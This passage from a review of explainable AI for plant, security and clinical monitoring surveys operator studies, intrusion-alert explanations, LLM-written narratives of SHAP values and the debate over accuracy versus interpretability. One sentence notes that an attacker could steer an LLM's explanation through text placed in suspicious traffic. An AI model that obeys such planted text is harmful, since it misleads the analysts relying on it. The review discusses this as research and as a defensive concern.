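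The attribution in the third stage is completely faithful, since the shares are the actual terms of the score. It would also pass a deletion test, because replacing sensor 4's reading with 4 would reduce the score to zero. A counterfactual explanation would identify the same sensor. All three describe the model correctly, but an operator who relied on any of them would go to the wrong end of the pipe.

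A real autoencoder stores more numbers and often reads data over a period, so it can learn that heat takes time to travel. The problem can still arise when a fault spreads between sensors that normally move together. Adding up the errors over the whole episode may not solve it either, because sensors 1 and 4 tie at 35% each if the first three stages last equally long. The order in which the readings changed is better evidence of where the fault began, so the operator needs to see the trends as well as each sensor's share of the error.

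### The dashboard at Boxberg

*XAI for Anomaly Analysis by Power Plant Operators*, by Dix, Koltermann and colleagues, describes a dashboard for an autoencoder at the Boxberg power plant. The team came from the engineering company ABB, the plant's owner LEAG and the consultancy Capgemini. They wanted to know whether operators could use explanations to learn about the plant's condition as well as about the model.

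For each anomaly, the dashboard showed:

- a ring-shaped chart of each sensor's share of the error;
- the actual trend of a chosen sensor next to the rebuilt one;
- past anomalies with a similar pattern of errors across the sensors;
- the alarms that the plant's ordinary control system had raised at the same time.

In September 2023, the team presented the dashboard at the company's training centre and interviewed five operators for about 15 minutes each. Their experience ranged from a few months to 40 years. The operators rated each dashboard element from 0 ("not helpful at all") to 4 ("absolutely helpful").

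All five operators gave the chart of sensor shares the highest rating, because it would help them decide where to send a field operator. Most also gave the trend comparison the highest rating. On their existing screens, they have to look up a sensor's normal limits elsewhere in the control system. The operators said the list of alarms would save them from searching for the relevant ones, though Dix and colleagues had doubted it would add anything, since operators can already see every alarm. Past anomalies would be most useful where the logbook recorded the cause and the repair.

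The study did not compare how well operators diagnosed faults with and without the explanations, so the ratings cannot show whether the explanations helped them understand the plant's condition. The dashboard's developers also conducted the interviews, which may have encouraged favourable answers.

The element operators liked best can identify the wrong sensor, and the trend comparison does not fully protect against this. Dix and colleagues describe the rebuilt trend as an approximation of normal behaviour, but the fault itself can distort it. In the third stage of the pipe example, the chart would show a "normal" temperature 3 degrees above the usual one, so sensor 4's healthy reading would look too cold.

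Buttons for confirming or rejecting an anomaly caused the most concern. Operators worried that "chronic dissenters" would reject everything, and that a model retrained on their responses would stop showing real anomalies. A conscientious operator could do similar damage if she inspects a sensor, finds nothing wrong and rejects the alarm when there is a real fault, because this labels the fault as normal.

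### When the highlight is in the wrong place

*The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) tested how people react when an explanation points them to a spot where nothing is wrong. In each of two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool looked at pictures of a mould holding 81 chocolate bars. They had five seconds to decide whether one of the bars was faulty.

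Before each picture, a simulated AI announced whether the chocolate was faulty or okay. In one half of the experiment, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the AI announced one, while in the other half participants saw only the announcement. Comparing the two halves therefore isolates the effect of the box, which was not possible in most of the hospital studies.

The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest fault to see. The table gives its results for moulds that did contain a fault.

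| AI's output | Faults found: announcement only | Faults found: with highlights | Looked at the fault: announcement only | Looked at the fault: with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Faulty", box on the fault | 67% | 98% | 74% | 94% |
| "Faulty", box in the wrong place | 71% | 46% | 75% | 54% |
| "Okay", no box | 57% | 49% | 69% | 68% |

Highlights helped overall. Across all trials in the second experiment, errors fell from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time fell from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. In the first experiment, which mixed easier and harder faults, errors fell from 14.3% to 8.7%.

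Misplaced highlights had the opposite effect, leading many participants to reject correct warnings. Eye tracking showed that participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the mould outside the highlighted box, compared with 2.6 seconds when the AI only announced a fault, so they looked at the fault less often. They would have been right every time if they had simply accepted the word "faulty", but many checked the box, saw intact chocolate and decided that the AI was mistaken.

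The same shortcut worked well for false alarms, where the AI announced a fault and the box marked one of the bars in a flawless mould. Participants answered a second faster with highlights than without them, and made no more errors. But they could not tell from the box alone whether the alarm was false or the highlight was misplaced. Each participant saw 15 cases of each, so when the box contained no fault, there was an even chance of a fault elsewhere.

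When the AI missed a fault and showed no box, highlights made no clear difference. The drop from 57% to 49% could be due to chance, and participants looked at the fault about as often in both halves. Müller and colleagues also note that people using highlights did about equally badly with a misplaced box and with no box. The misplaced box removed the advantage of having been told, correctly, that there was a fault.

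A correct box raised detection by about 31 percentage points, and a misplaced one lowered it by about 25. By a rough calculation, boxes would therefore increase detection overall as long as fewer than about 55% of those on correctly detected faults were misplaced. In the experiment, 18% were misplaced. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way if errors became more common.

Plant operators know their equipment and usually have more than five seconds, so they may search more thoroughly than the study's participants. But real faults are far rarer in plants than in the study, where two-thirds of the moulds were faulty. An operator used to false alarms has more reason to stop searching once the first suspected component, sensor 4 in the pipe example, turns out to be working.

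### What operators made of the explanations

The Boxberg study was part of EXPLAIN, a European research project with 15 partners that ran from May 2022 to April 2025. EXPLAIN researchers also tested explanations with 14 control-room operators in Sweden, eight from a copper mine and six from a pulp mill. *Assessing Explainability in Time Series Models* (Brorsson, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the tests, and *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues, 2024) reports the interviews.

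Each model in these trials forecast one important quantity so that operators could anticipate problems. At the mine, this was copper recovery in flotation, the stage that separates copper minerals from crushed rock. At the mill, it was the Kappa number, which measures how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres, remains in the pulp. The models were neural networks that also produced a weight for each input.

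The screen showed these weights as a matrix of sensor importance, along with the moments when each sensor had mattered most. It also showed how precise past forecasts had been and, on request, individual sensor readings. Operators explored the screen while thinking aloud and compared its parts. They mainly used the matrix to decide which sensors to look at first. The information about individual moments mostly repeated what the matrix showed.

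In the forward-simulation test, the researchers covered a new forecast with a sheet of paper and asked each operator to predict it. Only two of seven operators at the mill and two of six at the mine relied on the explanations. These group sizes do not match the six and eight operators who took part. The others checked their usual sensors and predicted the process as they would on any shift. Brorsson and colleagues do not report how accurate the predictions were.

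Even accurate predictions of the model's forecasts would have been hard to interpret. If the model forecasts the process well, an operator who understands the process will often make the same forecast, whether or not she understands the model. Brorsson and colleagues therefore recommend using a balance of correct and incorrect forecasts, since an operator who can predict an incorrect one has learned something about the model.

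The interviews revealed several misunderstandings:

- **Importance taken for cause.** Operators with little knowledge of AI thought that the important inputs were what would change the result. Some were puzzled that Kappa was important for forecasting Kappa. Past values help to predict future ones, but an operator cannot treat the pulp by adjusting its Kappa number.
- **Precision taken for a limit.** Some read the bands showing the accuracy of past forecasts as the range in which the process should stay. Even after the researchers had corrected this, operators generally did not use the bands to judge a forecast.
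- **A forecast taken for control.** Most thought that the model adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the results. A few believed that it could act on the plant, for example by changing the dose of chemicals.

The mine's operators also struggled because the screen left out sensors they normally use, while the matrix included items such as the day of the month. Some operators understood the matrix but disagreed with the model's priorities.

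Zhang and colleagues conclude that explanations should fit the way operators already think about the process. They argue that showing the variables operators consider essential gives operators a basis for judging a forecast, even if those variables differ from those the model used. This would make the screen easier to read, but it could hide a serious fault in the model. An operator who sees that the model did not use an essential sensor has good reason to distrust its forecast, but she would not see this if the designers put the sensor on the chart anyway.

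A few operators said they would lose confidence in the model if its forecasts turned out to be wrong. They also wanted an easy way to give feedback and to learn what effect it had. The EXPLAIN Project's guidebook *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries* adds that operators often do not distinguish between the model and its explanation. Müller's participants similarly took an empty box as proof that the verdict was wrong.

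### Past cases at the pulp mill

A later EXPLAIN prototype was based on what operators already do. For *Designing Explainable and Counterfactual-Based AI Interfaces for Operators in Process Industries*, Zhang, Methnani and colleagues interviewed and observed ten operators during their shifts at two Swedish pulp and paper plants. When Kappa strays from its target, operators plot related variables over the past eight hours or so and look for one that has changed. If that fails, they search for a similar situation weeks, months or a year earlier and see what worked then.

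The prototype automated this search. An operator could see a forecast outside the desired range of 27 to 32, along with five similar past cases in which Kappa had stayed within it. She could then plot any sensor's current readings against those from a past case. A second panel showed the importance of each input in the current case and the past one.

The researchers call the past cases counterfactuals, although a standard counterfactual is the smallest change to the current readings that would alter the forecast. A past case may differ from the present in dozens of ways, many of them irrelevant. Its advantage is that it really happened, whereas the smallest change may be physically impossible.

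Five operators tried the prototype in February 2024. Four said past cases and importance together helped them most to understand the forecast. For deciding what to adjust, three chose past cases alone and one chose both. In the interviews, however, some relied mainly on past cases. Operators were dissatisfied when a past case did not closely match the current readings, and they wanted to know what else was happening at the time.

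The prototype's one serious defect was that some sensors had the wrong names. The team found the error too late to correct it and asked the operators to treat the screen as a mock-up. All five operators still gave 6 out of 7 to the statement that they had understood the importance chart. They may have understood only what such a chart is for, since they could not have used a mislabelled one to find a fault.

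### Showing what automation is doing

The operators who mistook a forecasting model for a controller made an understandable error. Their plants are full of automatic controllers, and human-factors researchers have long argued that screens should show what such equipment is doing, a principle they call automation transparency. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) distinguishes this "seeing-into" transparency from the "seeing-through" kind, in which automation works so smoothly that people do not notice it. As a warning about the second kind, the paper cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose developers deliberately hid an automatic flight-control function from pilots.

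*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments on transparency that lets operators see into the automation. Licensed operating crews took part in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. In the first two experiments, the screens showed the activity of automation attached to individual components, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and the crews performed better. In the third, a dedicated display showed the activity of automation that carried out whole operating procedures, and the benefit did not appear. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution about extending the transparency principle to automation that acts as an agent.

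Research outside nuclear power gives a mixed picture. The best-known design framework comes from military research and has three levels: what the automation is trying to do, why, and what it expects to happen. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments based on it:

- **Performance** sometimes improved with more transparency and sometimes did not.
- **Workload** mostly showed weak effects that could be due to chance, although one study found large effects on some aspects of it.
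- **Trust** rose convincingly in some experiments, but in another only during certain parts of the task.

This is a more sceptical reading of the military evidence than Sanneman and Shah's.

Meta-analyses have not settled whether automation transparency improves performance. Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency*, set out to quantify its benefits for use in models of human performance. Rajabiyazdi, a member of Skraaning and Jamieson's research group, analysed ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. But Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it was more transparent. Letting them choose the amount of information gave no further benefit over a fixed setting, which is relevant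 to EXPLAIN's preference for details on demand.

Even a consistent benefit would not carry over directly to anomaly detectors. Suppose an interlock stops a pump when the water in a tank falls below 2 metres. Because an engineer wrote that rule, the screen can show it in full, along with the current water level and the pump's stopped status. The operator can check each part, and together they explain why the pump is not running.

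An autoencoder contains no such rule. Its score depends on thousands of learned weights, and a chart of each sensor's share of that score shows where the readings differ from the rebuilt values, but not why. The detector also does not act on the plant, so a full account of what it did would still leave the operator to find the fault. The nuclear experiments therefore support displays of what controllers and interlocks are doing more than they support attribution charts. Operators need to be able to tell the two apart when a control room has both. After their trials, Zhang and colleagues stressed that designers should make clear that the forecasting model can only analyse and predict, not act on the process.

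## Intrusion alerts for drones and networks

An intrusion detector is a model that monitors network traffic and warns of possible attacks. It uses features such as the size of data packets, the time between them and the type of connection. In a company, the warning goes to a security analyst, who can dismiss it, investigate further or disconnect the affected machine. A drone's detector may combine radio traffic with readings from the aircraft. After a warning, the drone's operator may have to decide whether to abandon the flight, which could save the drone from a real attack but would end the mission needlessly if the alarm were false.

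### An opponent who can change the data

Unlike failing pumps, attackers try to avoid detection. If they suspect that the detector counts connections per minute, they can slow down. They can also trigger harmless alarms to keep the analysts busy. Even an accurate explanation can help them. A dishonest colleague can use a counterfactual meant to show analysts how the detector works, such as "with fewer than 50 connections a minute, there would have been no alarm", to avoid triggering it.

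*Detecting/Explaining Industrial Hacks*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes such insiders and tainted spare parts as threats to industrial plants whose control networks are not connected to the internet. Researchers at the University of Bristol ran two anomaly detectors on data from a water-treatment testbed, and together the detectors caught 40 of 41 attacks. The team added SHAP, LIME and two other methods to show operators what had caused each alarm. The article reports no test with operators, and the attacks came from an existing dataset, so no attacker was adapting to the explanations. The experiments with people described below also lacked an attacker who adapted to the explanations.

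Security staff also get less feedback than clinicians. Clinicians can see within five minutes whether a patient's oxygen drops, whereas a successful intruder may stay hidden for months. Nurses and doctors using sepsis alerts learned from experience when to trust them, but a security analyst has less chance to do so because she may never find out that she wrongly dismissed an alert.

### Asking a chatbot about the alarm

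*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, 2026) compared two ways of explaining drone alerts. One was a dashboard of charts, and the other was a chat window where a large language model (LLM) answered typed questions. The 57 participants, who had experience with AI or machine learning, reviewed 20 alerts after the event. The detector was wrong about six of them.

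Participants found the chat more useful but reported almost the same trust with both formats (4.23 and 4.20). Relative AI reliance, the share of their own mistakes that participants corrected when the detector was right, was 0.50 with the dashboard and 0.48 with the chat. Relative self-reliance, the share of right answers they kept when the detector was wrong, was 0.29 with the dashboard but only 0.11 with the chat.

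These reliance figures are not sound evidence about drone operators. The means, standard deviations and test statistics in Nguyen's results table match those of an earlier experiment on loan applications, except for two accuracy averages, and Nguyen does not cite that experiment. Different people doing a different task would not produce figures that match to two decimal places. The test statistics also depend on the number of participants, which was 306 in the loan study. Whatever the reason for the match, the two papers cannot count as independent results, and the match casts doubt on Nguyen's other figures too.

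He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) ran the earlier experiment, reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* People recruited online judged whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was wrong about three of them. A control group saw the advice without an explanation. The other groups could look up the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP and counterfactuals, through different interfaces.

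| Average | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chat | LLM chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |

Every interface with explanations made people more likely to abandon a correct answer, and the LLM chat did so significantly more than the dashboard. The differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The LLM group also took the longest, averaging 62 minutes for the whole study compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

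The LLM chat reduced the number of correct answers people gave the most, and their trust ratings for it were, if anything, slightly lower than for the dashboard.

The LLM group also understood the model least. When He and colleagues asked people which three features had influenced their decisions, the LLM group's answers matched the SHAP ranking worst. The researchers suggest that people felt they understood the AI better than they did. Some participants simply asked the chatbot whether it thought the applicant was creditworthy, according to the chat records, which may also help explain the result.

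The exact size of the effect is uncertain. The AI was wrong only three times, so each person had at most three chances to keep a right answer against its advice. The researchers also recruited the LLM group later than the others, and the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Showing the analyst less

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant meant to help analysts by choosing which information to show them. Each alert in the study's two public datasets has 47 or 83 features, grouped into categories such as packet counts and traffic content. The assistant learns which categories earlier analysts looked at for each kind of alert and suggests the most relevant ones for a new alert.

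Singh and colleagues simulated the "earlier analysts" because records of real investigations are scarce. They trained software agents to request categories one at a time and then classify the alert, rewarding correct, confident answers and slightly penalizing unnecessary requests. ContextBuddy learned to imitate the agents' choices. When the agents later used its suggestions, their accuracy improved on both datasets, although in about 15 cases an agent dropped a correct answer because the new information made it more confident in a wrong one.

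Thirteen people, twelve of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, then tried the assistant. Each participant classified four alerts in each of three conditions: with all the features, with only the features ContextBuddy had selected, and with the option to switch between the two.

| | All features | Selected features | Free to switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
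| Seconds per alert | 187 | 142 | 183 |
| Trust in the explanations | 5.23 | 4.95 | 4.94 |

The improvement of 21 percentage points came with slightly lower trust, whereas a persuasive explanation would have raised it. People using the selected features also did better than ContextBuddy alone, which classified 75% of the alerts correctly, but this comparison is weak because there were only 12 alerts. In contrast, the anaesthesiologists using Prescience did worse than the model alone.

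In all three conditions, participants saw SHAP evidence for and against each type of attack, with no recommended answer, next to figures for typical past traffic. The conditions differed in the number of features shown, so the study does not show that adding an explanation helped. The result supports shorter explanations, provided they keep the right features.

Much of the improvement came from false positives. Participants got 34 of 52 decisions right with all the features and 45 of 52 right with the selected ones. Seven of the 11 additional right answers were for false positives, which everyone got wrong when they saw all the features. Each participant judged only one false positive per condition, so a single easier example could have had a large effect.

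Accuracy fell back to 65.4% when people could switch between the full and selected features. They described the two views as different versions of the assistant, and when the versions disagreed, some followed one and some the other. This condition always came last, so fatigue may also have contributed to the drop. Experienced analysts might make better use of the choice, but Singh and colleagues left tests with professionals to future work.

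### Four explanations for security analysts

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* did include professionals. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security each judged 16 simulated alerts, four with each type of explanation:

- **Confidence display:** a bar and colours showing how likely the AI considered a threat.
- **Written reason:** two or three sentences from an LLM, moving from an observation to a conclusion.
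- **Counterfactual:** a condition that would have changed the recommendation, such as the sender not being on a list of known threats, sometimes with sliders.
- **Hybrid:** the confidence bar, with a written reason available on request.

| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
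| Workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust score (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Judgements changed after the explanation | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

People were fastest with the written reason, but significantly less accurate than with the counterfactual or the hybrid. Accuracy did not differ significantly between those two. Novices tended to accept the written reason uncritically, while several professionals hesitated to trust it. People worked hardest with the counterfactual, inspecting it for an average of seven seconds per alert, which suggests that they were checking the AI's logic instead of just reading its conclusion.

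In this study, unlike the ContextBuddy study, the most trusted format was also the most accurate. The paper's "trust calibration" score comes from a questionnaire about how much people trusted the system, so it does not measure whether they trusted the right recommendations. Similarly, the count of changed judgements does not separate corrections from new mistakes.

The study also had no group that saw the recommendation without an explanation, so all four formats could have been worse than no explanation. The harmless events were synthetic, and an LLM-based template produced the recommendations, which may have made the alerts tidier than real ones. Each format's accuracy was calculated from 96 decisions, half of them made by students. The author, Mona Rajhans, a manager at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recommends larger tests in working security centres before anyone generalises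 from the results.

### When a language model narrates the alarm

In the loan study's chat, one model produced the advice and an LLM put the explanation of that advice into words. An intrusion detector can use the same arrangement. The detector gives a score, a method such as SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and the LLM turns the resulting table into a paragraph. The paragraph can be wrong because the SHAP values don't reflect how the detector reached its score, or because the LLM describes those values incorrectly.

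Suppose a drone's detector gives its radio link a score of 0.80, where the average is 0.20. SHAP attributes +0.45 to a high packet rate, +0.25 to repeated commands and −0.10 to the signal strength. The LLM writes: "The high packet rate, repeated commands and unusual signal strength suggest that someone is jamming the link." But the signal strength lowered the score. The LLM also added the claim about jamming, since nothing in these values identifies the type of attack. The operator might change radio channels when the real problem is an attacker resending recorded commands.

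*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a way to catch some of these errors. An LLM extracts each feature's rank, sign and value from the text, and the system compares them with the SHAP table and sends back corrections. This would catch the mistake about signal strength. A check limited to those three items would miss the claim about jamming, which does not concern any feature's rank, sign or value.

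*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) used the same three criteria to compare several LLMs. All gave at least 90% of the feature values correctly on every dataset, but made more mistakes about ranks and signs. More expensive models generally made fewer errors. The paper attributes some errors to LLMs following their prior expectations instead of the table, and others to LLMs misstating facts to justify an unfavourable decision. In one comparison, the LLM correctly named the most important feature for 90% of men but only 65% of women, because it tended to name a feature that women's results depended on less often.

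The same weakness could matter in security. An LLM that falls back on the usual reasons for an alarm will do worst when the cause is unusual, as it is with a new kind of attack. If the LLM reads file names or messages from the suspicious traffic, an attacker may also be able to steer the explanation through what they write there.

*EvalxNLP* (2025), a tool for comparing explanation methods, tells the LLM to describe only the scores. This precaution is sensible but may not be enough. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that a credit-risk system that followed the research literature's recommendations still failed a minimal check of faithfulness. The paper argues that a wrong narrative does more harm than a wrong table because readers prefer prose to tables. Both this paper and *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) favour a separate step that checks the text before anyone reads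 it.

*NEURON* (2026) reports more encouraging evidence from a clinical system. The system's narratives mentioned features that carried 94% of the total SHAP weight, and they scored 0.79 for making sense of the prediction, compared with 0.27 for the raw SHAP output. The 94% coverage shows that the narratives left out little of importance, but it does not show that they described each feature correctly or added nothing.

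### How fluent text affects judgement

Even a faithful narrative may not help the reader decide. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had LLMs describe a model's forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use and the SHAP values for them. Adding this text did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks tested. In the task of judging the size of the forecast's error, accuracy was 41.7% with the SHAP values and the model's past performance, and 39.2% when the text was added.

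Readers were more confident when they had text, and a control with uninformative text suggested that the mere presence of text was the cause. In the error-judging task, however, most of the rise in confidence came from the SHAP values and performance figures, and the further increase from the text could be due to chance. The most worrying result for intrusion detection was that readers with the text were less likely to flag the forecast as unreliable when the input was unlike the training data, apparently because the text gave a plausible reason for the strange input.

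However, the readers in all five experiments were LLMs standing in for people, and they were the same two models that had written the text. Lukassen and colleagues found no sign that this changed their main conclusions, but people might be either more or less suspicious of odd inputs than the models were.

Most studies with people have looked at LLMs explaining their own answers, which is a different task from describing a detector. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 308 people that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. The outcome was better in *LLM4Trust* (2026), where 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether to trust someone or something. Their accuracy was 29% higher and their confidence 25% higher with an LLM's explanations than without them.

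The content of the text may explain some of the difference. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people science and maths problems that were too hard for them to solve, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of text. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

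| Text with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 53% | 0.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.5 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.5 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.6 |

The figures do not support Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided text helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Measured by *d′*, people did better with any of the three kinds of text than with none, and with about 100 judgements of each sort per group, the differences between the three could easily be due to chance. The two-sided text differed mainly in making people more cautious, and it was the only one of the three in the table that lowered acceptance of wrong answers.

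Whether that caution is useful depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. A drone operator deciding whether an alarm is real would probably catch more attacks with a one-sided narrative, but would also abandon more flights unnecessarily. Rajhans recommends including evidence against the alarm, for example stating that a threat is 80% likely but that the suspected intruder has not yet moved to other machines. The analyst can check the second statement in the network's records. Kim and colleagues found a similar benefit from giving people something to check. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the LLM supplied sources or when its explanation visibly contradicted itself.

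## Weighing explanation against accuracy

Developers of monitoring models often assume that a model people can understand will be less accurate than a black box. Critics reply that the loss in accuracy is usually small and sometimes zero. Most of the dispute concerns the model's accuracy alone, but a warning only helps if the operator acts on it. A slightly less accurate model could therefore prevent more harm if operators responded better to its warnings.

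### The curve DARPA drew

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, illustrated the assumption that better-performing methods are harder to explain with a graph in its 2016 announcement of an explainable AI programme. One axis shows performance and the other shows ease of explanation, with deep learning at the high-performing end and decision trees at the explainable end. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, call the graph "notional", and it plots no measurements.

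DARPA hoped to improve the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Some of its 11 development teams changed deep networks to learn more explainable features, and others worked on interpretable models. A third strategy, "model induction", builds an approximate explainable model by observing how a black box responds to different inputs. DARPA also planned to test people with explanations, with partial explanations and without any, a comparison that most of the hospital studies described earlier lack.

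Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Rudin, who co-authored several of the seizure models described earlier, objects that the graph of this trade-off has no units on its axes. She also questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She criticises comparing models only once on a fixed dataset, because in practice analysts look at a model's results, find mistakes in the data and retrain the model.

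When Cynthia Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved accuracy much more, because it exposed errors in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced.

### What Rudin claims

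Rudin's argument mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. She says that simple models often perform about as well as deep networks on such data once it has been carefully prepared. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs, but a list of three rules based on age, sex and earlier offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county.

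Longer lists of inputs also create more chances for mistakes. If staff enter 130 items by hand and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of cases will contain at least one error. Sensors remove some of this risk, but hospital models also use diagnoses, drug records and other items that people type in.

Another of her arguments concerns information the model lacks, such as a patient's asthma in the case of Prescience. A doctor who can see that a score leaves out asthma at least knows to account for it herself, whereas with a black box she may not know whether the model already includes it.

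Rudin accepts that interpretable models can take more expertise and computing time to build. She also allows that some high-stakes task might need a complete black box, though she had not encountered such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. Her experience is relevant, but it comes from problems she chose, and few of them involved raw sensor signals.

### The Rashomon set

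Rudin's technical argument uses the Rashomon set, named after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. It is the set of all models whose error is within a small margin of the best. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define it as

*R*(*θ*) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f\**) + *θ* }.

Here *F* is the class of models being considered, *L* is the error on the training data, *f\** is the model with the lowest error and *θ* is the margin. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets at most 11% wrong. A small decision tree with an error of 10.8% is in the set, but a linear model with an error of 14% is not.

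A large Rashomon set is more likely to contain a simple model. Each model can be represented as a point, with models that give similar outputs close together. If every complex model has a simple one within some distance *δ*, then a Rashomon set that contains a whole ball of radius *δ* around a complex model must also contain a simple model. If the set is too thin to contain such a ball, the nearest simple model may fall outside it.

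Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why noisy outcomes tend to enlarge the set of models that perform about equally well. Two patients with identical readings may fare differently because sepsis also depends on unrecorded factors, so no model can tell them apart. A complex model may memorise which of them became ill, but this will not help it predict the next patient's outcome. Developers therefore have to restrict the model's complexity, and many of the remaining models have similar accuracy.

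The set of models that perform about equally well on a dataset is hard to measure directly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests a simpler test, which is to run several very different algorithms on the same data. Similar results suggest that the set is large and that an interpretable model is worth searching for. For example, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that one small decision tree matched black boxes on credit data, with an AUC of 0.790. The credit-scoring company FICO had supplied the data for a competition in which entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it.

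The argument implies that an accurate simple model is likely to exist under certain conditions, but not that one exists for every task. The condition that every complex model has a simple model close to it may not hold. A model can also be simple in the mathematical sense, such as a polynomial of lower degree, without being any easier for a nurse to read.

Rudin concedes that problems with little noise, such as computer vision and language, are different. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so a complex network can keep improving. Monitoring includes both sorts of problem. Predicting whether a patient will have sepsis in four hours is noisy, while recognising a pattern already visible in a waveform is closer to vision. Experts may still disagree about how to label that pattern, as they did for nearly half of the EEG comparisons described earlier. Rudin's argument therefore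 supports simple models more strongly for forecasting from well-chosen features than for reading raw signals.

### Models between a line and a black box

Many comparisons make interpretable models look weak by choosing a very simple one. A linear model must assume that risk rises or falls by the same amount for each extra year of age or breath per minute. A generalised additive model replaces each straight line with a curve:

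score = *f₁*(breathing rate) + *f₂*(blood pressure) + *f₃*(age) + …

In an additive model, the operator can read each input's curve separately. For example, a curve can show risk rising when breathing is either too slow or too fast, which a straight line cannot. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) reports that additive models with very different curves can predict about equally well. Developers can therefore choose the version that users find easiest to read without losing much accuracy.

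An additive model computes its score by adding up a separate curve for each input. If two inputs always move together, a developer can transfer part of one curve to the other without changing any prediction. In an extreme case, such as heart rate from two sensors, one version of the model may attribute the whole effect to the first sensor and another may attribute it to the second. The curves therefore may not show which reading matters in the patient, even though they show exactly how the model calculates its score. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several problems of this kind and urges restraint in calling such models interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

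*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared interpretable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. For predicting quantities, explainable boosting machines, which are additive models, and a method that searches for equations generally did best. For yes-or-no predictions, which include alarms, no method was consistently ahead, and the characteristics of a dataset did not predict which would do best. Developers of alarms would therefore have to try several. Some of the methods that produced the most compact models took much longer to train.

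Billa and colleagues did not test any black-box models, so their results cannot show whether interpretability reduces accuracy. They cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues that found strong evidence against a trade-off, mainly for additive models.

### Recent results on sensor data

*Explainable AI Using Inherently Interpretable Components for Wearable-based Health Monitoring* (Kuschel, Vieluf and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the clearest recent evidence that explainability can reduce accuracy. The study tested three approaches on data from wrist or ankle sensors. One task was to tell seizures from other periods in 37 patients with epilepsy. The other was to tell rest from stepping in 14 people, using heart rate, skin conductance and skin temperature.

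| Accuracy | Seizure or not | Rest or stepping |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network on the full signals | 87.8% | 99.0% |
| Neural network on summary statistics, explained with SHAP | 82.6% | 95.4% |
| Linear model on averages of interpretable components | 63.6% | 81.1% |

The interpretable model did much worse, but it was linear and received only the average of each component over 30 or 60 seconds, which discards the order of events. An additive model with better features might have closed some of the gap. For the stepping task, Kuschel and colleagues selected their deep networks using the same data on which they report accuracy, so the 99.0% is probably too high. Both datasets contained equal amounts of each class, whereas seizures are rare in daily life.

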